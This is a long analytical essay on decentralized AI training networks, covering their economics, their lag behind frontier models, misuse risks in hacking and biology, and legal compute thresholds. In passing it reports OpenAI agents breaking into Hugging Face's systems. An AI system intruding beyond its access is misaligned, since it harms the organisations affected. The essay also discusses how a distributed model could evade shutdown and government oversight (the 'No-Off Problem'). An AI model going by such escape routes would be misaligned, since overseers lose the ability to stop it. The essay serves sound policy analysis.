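Pluralis tested this on two existing models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand changes left the models' predictions practically the same, and the method slowed training by only 1.6 percent. The researchers also simulated a theft by joining stages from different times and retraining the result. This took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train from scratch, so a thief would avoid at most 40 percent of the training.

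The protection could fail in a very large network, because it relies on each stage having few copies. A frontier run on Pluralis-8B's design would need about two million cards spread over some 1,100 stages. If the network assigned cards to stages at random, the average number an attacker would need to hold every stage at the same moment, when all the parts still fit together, is

1,100 × (ln 1,100 + 0.58) ≈ 8,300 cards

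Renting enough RTX 4090s to make up 0.4 percent of the network would cost about $3,800 an hour, at 46 cents per card-hour. The network could restrict each participant to a single stage, but only if it could detect when many accounts belong to the same person.

Even with perfect protection, dividing ownership in proportion to hardware would favor those who already have the most hardware. In Pluralis-8B, Pluralis's own cards probably did about 60 percent of the arithmetic, so the company would have received most of the shares. Long points out that large data centers could join a network too. With 1 percent of the chips at New Carlisle, Amazon could outweigh the whole Covenant-72B network almost 20 to 1. Gensyn's larger rewards for early participants would instead concentrate ownership among insiders.

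Shared ownership also conflicts with open weights. Long's stated goal is an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large companies, but free copies of the model would destroy the value of the contributors' shares. The code and training data could still be public. Covenant AI instead let anyone download its model, and its contributors received coins but no right to charge for the model's use.

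### The sceptics' replies

Chips in many places can still have the same few owners. Heim and Pilz count about a dozen companies that could supply a frontier run, and that number stays the same however many sites the companies use. Even small data centers cost millions or billions of dollars, as Transformer points out, so spreading hardware over more sites adds few new owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, describes the hardware for centralized training as "concentrated in the hands of a few entities". Both sources mainly discuss whether governments can keep track of large runs, but their point about ownership also applies to market power.

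Epoch AI's estimate that the five best-supplied developers had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power does not refute this, because the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Cloud companies also collect data on how customers use rented hardware. A network of rented servers therefore depends on some of the companies whose power it is meant to reduce. Gaming cards are the main exception, since millions of people own them, but most of these cards have too little memory for a run like Pluralis-8B.

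Idle hardware may also become scarcer as more people use AI, because the owner of a spare chip can earn money by running models on it. The rental shortage of spring 2026 supports this. Even when chips sit idle, a large owner may use them before any network does, as Google's tests with temporarily available chips suggest.

The newest hardware gives large owners another advantage, because much of its speed comes from fast links between chips. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, a rack of 72 linked chips produced up to 12,587 tokens per second per chip, compared with 4,021 for a single server. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, and fast links make it practical to spread the experts over more chips. The test measured the speed of running a finished model, not of training one. The result is still a problem for Long's plan, because a model that can't leave the network has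 to run over the network's links, which are much slower than those inside a server.

Data and staff are concentrated too. In *Post-Training in the Open*, an account of the work that follows pretraining at the nonprofit Open Athena, Feuer (2026) writes that high-quality data for reinforcement learning is rarely public. Other new AI companies buy closed datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams. A network could also buy data, but it might have to show participants some of the data, which sellers may not allow.

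Open Athena's own project, Marin, suggests that a small team can overcome part of this disadvantage. Training its model Snowball used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of Covenant-72B's training compute. Feuer reports that Snowball matches the quality of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and is nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. These are the developers' own evaluations, but they suggest that a network with limited hardware could gain a lot from better methods, and a decentralized network could copy Marin's because they are published.

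### The "thousands" of processors in Pluralis-8B

Public claims about decentralized training sometimes make it sound much larger than it is. Jake Brukhman's July 2026 essay for Fair Observer, for example, refers to "thousands" of graphics processors. Contributors supplied 330 nodes and Pluralis supplied another 44. Even adding the 745 trainer programs, which needed no graphics card, brings the total to only about 1,100.

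Brukhman also writes that the Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B runs took place "entirely outside a corporate data center". This is very unlikely for Covenant-72B and doubtful for many of the machines in Pluralis-8B. He is right that neither run needed one giant facility, but that is a much weaker claim.

The essay cites Epoch AI's growth rates as evidence that the gap will close and leaves only the timing open, although Epoch AI itself did not expect it to close this decade. Long's 2024 essay thanks the account @jbrukh for comments on a draft. If that is Brukhman, he has followed Pluralis closely from early on, but this alone doesn't establish a financial interest.

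Long's economic argument is stronger. Open models are expensive to build and cost almost nothing to copy, so companies may stop releasing them. He notes that Alibaba had released three closed models in a row. But ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Long's prediction that free releases would end has not come true yet. Still, Meta had introduced two closed models days earlier, so the public's access to good models depends on what suits the company.

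### Marin's donated chips

Open Athena took another route to an independent open model by asking for the hardware. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the chips to the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was due to finish by 1 December.

According to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), the model finished pretraining early, on 5 November, after the full 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining had started in the second half of August, so it took about 11 weeks on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips, equivalent to roughly 1,900 H100s.

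Those figures imply a utilization of about 20 percent, no better than Covenant-72B's. Marin trained about six times as fast because it used about six times as much hardware. Renting that hardware for 11 weeks at $2.95 per H100-equivalent hour would cost roughly $10 million. A donation of that size produced five times the training compute of the largest completed permissionless run.

Some companies also pay for open models with investors' money. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes Trinity-Large-Thinking, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Arcee says training the base model took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and cost about $20 million.

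| Open model | Parameters (active for each token) | Who paid for the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion (all) | Participants, in return for TAO |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | A charitable foundation |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 400 billion (13 billion) | The developer's investors |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta |

Marin shows that a small independent team can train a large model when somebody gives it chips. But the project doesn't spread chip ownership, and it would need another gift for a larger run. Google donated the computing for its previous models. A network with paying customers could avoid this dependence, but today's networks haven't done so. Covenant-72B relied on the price of a volatile coin, and Pluralis-8B relied on Pluralis for most of its computing.

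Even Marin is far from the frontier. Its training compute was 1/200 of Grok 4's, and between 1/400 and 1/2,000 of the estimated frontier in late 2026.

### What a network behind the frontier would change

People can keep using open models they have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the weights. A network therefore gives the public something new only if it trains a better model than the best open one or improves an existing model. Covenant-72B was outdated when it came out, so it added little to what people could already use.

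Improving existing models looks more promising for now. Reinforcement learning works well over slow connections, and a network that starts from a strong open model can skip pretraining. The network could produce versions of the model that the original developer has no interest in making. The difficulty is getting good training data, as Feuer found.

A network would become more valuable if large companies stopped releasing open models. The existing models would become outdated, and a network could offer replacements that no single company could withhold. But donors and investors could also pay for replacements, and on current evidence they would get more training for their money from a rented cluster. The network would have an advantage mainly if cloud companies refused to rent chips for this purpose, or if nobody was willing to pay for the whole run.

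Brukhman expects specialized models in fields such as biology to matter more than a single general one, which would make frontier compute less important. Open Athena, for example, says its genetics model with 1 billion parameters is competitive with one that is 40 times as large and took almost 2,000 times the training compute. This helps small developers, but a model of that size doesn't need a worldwide network to train it.

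None of this would much weaken the leading companies' hold on the most capable models. They would still own or rent most of the hardware needed to train those models, and have the chips to run them for millions of customers. By Long's own reasoning, a network would struggle to change this gradually. If customers want only the best model, a general model that is years behind will earn too little to recruit the hardware the network needs to catch up.

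Dial argues that a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the best available, while a model meant for research loses value only gradually as it falls behind. A network whose models trail the best could therefore be useful to researchers and people who want a model they control, while the leading companies kept nearly all their customers.

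## A GPT-4-scale decentralized run: must a network reach the frontier to pose risks?

A network could cause harm without matching the leading companies, because what a model helps people do depends on its abilities rather than its rank. Suppose a network completed a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 and 40 times as much as Covenant-72B. As many volunteers as Folding@home had at its peak could come close to that with today's graphics cards. If the network used the best methods of late 2026, its model would be far better than GPT-4 and between eight months and two and a half years behind the frontier. It would probably be good enough to help with some cyberattacks. But companies already give away models closer to the frontier, so the run would add little danger unless those releases stopped.

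### What 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would buy

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. GPT-4 came out 3.75 years before December 2026, so at the low estimate an equally good model would now take

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3^3.75 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

At the high estimate of 60-fold progress a year, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three hours on a single H100. Nobody has shown anything like that, so progress at this level of capability can't have continued at that rate for almost four years. The low estimate is more believable, but the savings aren't automatic. Covenant-72B took more than 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP and roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

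How far the network would trail in time depends on both compute and methods, because the frontier advances through both. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(5 × algorithmic progress)

The frontier is plausibly at 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 50 to 250 times the hypothetical run. A network of about 1,750 replicas might also have a learning efficiency of only one quarter, which would widen the gap to a factor of 200 to 1,000.

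| Algorithmic progress per year | Lag with no learning loss | Lag at a learning efficiency of one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4 to 2.0 years | 2.0 to 2.6 years |
| 10× | 1.0 to 1.4 years | 1.4 to 1.8 years |
| 60× | 0.7 to 1.0 years | 0.9 to 1.2 years |

The twentyfold disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore only roughly doubles the lag. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains and better hardware to keep decentralized runs from trailing "that far behind the frontier". The table supports this for capability but not for compute, and its estimates are based on the assumption that the network's developers know everything the leading companies know.

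Existing models offer a check. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute next to scores on its Capabilities Index:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
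| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

At a learning efficiency of one quarter, the hypothetical run would have an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5. A network as skilled as those models' developers could have reached Grok 4's level by the start of 2026, and could do somewhat better with another year of improvements in methods. The best closed model of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, already scored 159.

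### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

The result depends heavily on which models one compares. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 five months later with less than a hundredth of the compute. If that were all algorithmic progress, the rate would be more than 100,000-fold a year, which is absurd. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 after only a month with about an eighth of the compute. Much of the apparent progress must come from differences between developers or errors in the compute figures, since Epoch AI calls the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

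The estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. The low estimates are mostly based on how well models predict text. The high ones compare the benchmark scores of finished models, which also reflect reinforcement learning, better data and distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation makes a model appear to need less compute than it did, because its compute figure leaves out the stronger model's. Some improvements also save more compute in large models than in small ones, so a rate measured at one size may not hold at another.

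For a network that trails the frontier, how fast it can catch up matters more than how fast discoveries are made, so the higher estimates are more relevant. But catching up takes the kind of skill that Open Athena says let its Snowball match GPT-OSS with little compute.

### When an old skill stays dangerous

The case for worrying about absolute capability is that a better model's existence doesn't by itself make people safer from a weaker one. Biology is the clearest example. If a model could supply the expertise someone lacked to make a dangerous pathogen, it could still do so years later, when people would still be vulnerable and vaccines would still take time to develop and distribute.

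There is little public evidence from 2026 on how much open models help with this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but the test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it measures safeguards rather than ability. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, close to the 92.9 percent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so open models evidently know a lot of science. Neither result shows whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory with the model's help.

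The evidence on hacking is more direct. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the full 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, at roughly half the cost per run. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

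A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

The opposing argument is that defenders have stronger models and can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An older model that could have exploited one of those bugs can't do so in an updated browser.

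But a fix protects only those who install it, and it reveals the weakness to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic warns that anyone who hasn't installed a patch now faces a much larger threat.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week,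 which is faster than a hospital can.

So a lag behind the frontier helps most when defenders use the time to prepare. AISI treats the lag as time for them to do so before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a network's model trailed the frontier by a year or more, a company like Mozilla would have plenty of time, but the model would be almost as dangerous as a new one to an organization that never updates its computers. In biology, a lag helps only if governments use it to improve detection, vaccines and other defenses.

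### What the run would add to existing open models

A model's absolute capability determines how much harm it could do, but not how much of that harm a new training run would add. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. A new decentralized model should therefore be compared with the best model that anyone can download.

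| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results also suggest that public benchmarks understate the lag. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Mythos Preview 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, but they scored 42 and 80 percent on a private test that CAISI wrote.

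Eight months would be among the shortest lags the hypothetical run could achieve. As long as companies keep releasing such models, the run would at best duplicate one that is already available. Leaving out safeguards would also matter little because, as CAISI notes, users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

If companies were no longer willing to release open models, the network would make new capabilities public once it surpassed the last one released. Suppose that model was four to eight months behind the frontier and the network repeated its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run with newer methods. Ignoring any learning losses, the network would surpass it in two to four years at 3-fold algorithmic progress, and in less than a year at 60-fold.

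Developers have at least begun to hesitate before releasing model weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released that model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, but a two-week delay hardly affects the comparison.

### Why further training is easier to distribute

If open releases stopped, a network could also start from the last open model and improve it through reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections because most of the machines only generate attempts at problems. Those machines don't store gradients or optimizer state, so they need about 2 bytes of memory per parameter instead of 16.

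Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe the largest test of this idea over the internet. Prime Intellect further trained Alibaba's QwQ-32B on mathematics and programming in rounds:

1. A trusted cluster sent the latest parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, to the contributors' machines through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average.
2. The contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems.
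3. Programs scored the answers, and trusted validators checked samples of the work.
4. The cluster used the 4,096 answers for eight updates to the model, which took about 22 minutes.

The contributors' machines downloaded more per round than Covenant-72B's nodes did. At the median US home speed, one download would take 26 minutes. But the machines could keep generating answers with parameters up to two rounds old, and they uploaded little more than text. Even if all 4,096 answers had reached the maximum length, the whole network would have uploaded only about half a gigabyte.

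Checking is also easier than in pretraining. Each machine sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A validator could run a finished answer through the model in one pass and compare the result with that record, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. The system also assigned problems at random so contributors couldn't pick easy ones, and it could detect a machine running a compressed copy of the model. That makes participation harder for households, since the full model takes up 62 gigabytes and would need at least three gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

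Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username, two of whom appear to be co-authors. The list may be incomplete, but the run's total of more than 800 nodes is weak evidence of how many people were involved. Prime Intellect also controlled the entire cluster that changed the model.

INTELLECT-2 barely improved on QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent and its score on a programming benchmark from 66.1 to 67.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they don't know whether decentralization was the cause.

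Prime Intellect's next model did much better. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) starts from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Air and reports higher scores than Z.ai's finished version on every benchmark tested, and higher scores than the three times larger GLM-4.5 on several. These are the developer's own results, and Prime Intellect ran the training centrally. They show that an outside team can improve an open model considerably, but nobody has yet achieved a similar gain by training over the internet.

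This kind of training works best when a program can score answers. That is often possible for code, so programming and hacking skills could improve this way. It is much harder for laboratory biology, where testing an answer may take an experiment.

### Spread, shutdown and oversight

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to help spread advanced capabilities, especially if companies stop publishing weights. Long expects it to reduce misuse, because nobody could take a model out of the network he proposes and privately retrain it for harmful purposes. Many owners would have to agree to changes, and outsiders could look for hidden flaws because the training data and methods would be public. He therefore argues in *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, the workshop version of his 2024 paper, that decentralization reduces the risks of frontier AI.

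That argument depends on properties that today's networks lack. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and retrain it, and Pluralis Research has all of Pluralis-8B's parameters. Shared ownership wouldn't guarantee good decisions, because the owners earn money when people use the model. Publishing the training recipe doesn't reveal everything the finished model will do, since developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it.

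Long also expects cooperation to weaken the race between AI companies, because a network would have more computing power than any of them. A network 50 to 250 times behind the frontier would have no such effect, because the leading companies could ignore it.

The two papers agree more on shutdown. Long calls the "No-Off Problem" the core risk of his own proposal. A company can switch off its servers, but a model spread across many owners keeps running as long as enough of them stay online. A profitable model would give owners a reason to stay and would attract replacements for those who left. Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could join a training run and ruin it with bad updates. This would help less as networks got better at rejecting false work, and it would do nothing about a model that had already finished training.

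Kryś and colleagues point out that open weights alone don't cause the same problem, because running a powerful model for many users still takes specialized hardware, mostly in data centers that governments can find. A peer-to-peer network that also ran the model would remove that point of control. But this control is already weak for smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card match a given level of frontier performance within a year.

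No large run has yet been beyond its organizer's control. Prime Intellect could have stopped INTELLECT-2 by switching off its cluster, and Pluralis-8B could not have continued without Pluralis's own nodes. Several startups want to build networks without these central parts, and The No-Off Problem is a reason for caution about such networks.

Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could weaken Heim and Pilz's argument that governments have only a few chip owners to watch, because such training needs neither large facilities nor fast links between them. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well. INTELLECT-2's small gains justify his caution, but the concern about oversight will grow if companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

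Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad overall. They say governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind and defenses improve in the meantime. Models trained by decentralized networks are currently far behind, but whether defenses improve in time varies greatly by system, from a browser that updates itself to a hospital's old computers.

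### The runs against legal thresholds

Several laws use training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model might be. The largest decentralized runs have passed only the lowest threshold:

| Training compute | What it means in law | Decentralized runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines generally treat a model above this level that generates text, images or video as general-purpose AI | Covenant-72B, and probably Consilience 40B |
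| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | None |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, count a model as a frontier model | None |

INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B stayed below 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the 10²⁵ threshold and about 200 times as much to reach 10²⁶. The hypothetical run would use twice the compute of the 10²⁵ threshold and a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. An open network whose model passed 10²⁵ FLOP could lose its exemption from some AI Act duties, which applies to free and open models only if they don't pose systemic risk.

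The thresholds are a poor guide to what such a network could do. GPT-4 is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are below it and score at least 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The EU can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which makes sense when methods improve this fast. If a decentralized run has low learning efficiency, the threshold would overstate the model's capability, because the law counts all the compute used, including compute that didn't improve the model.
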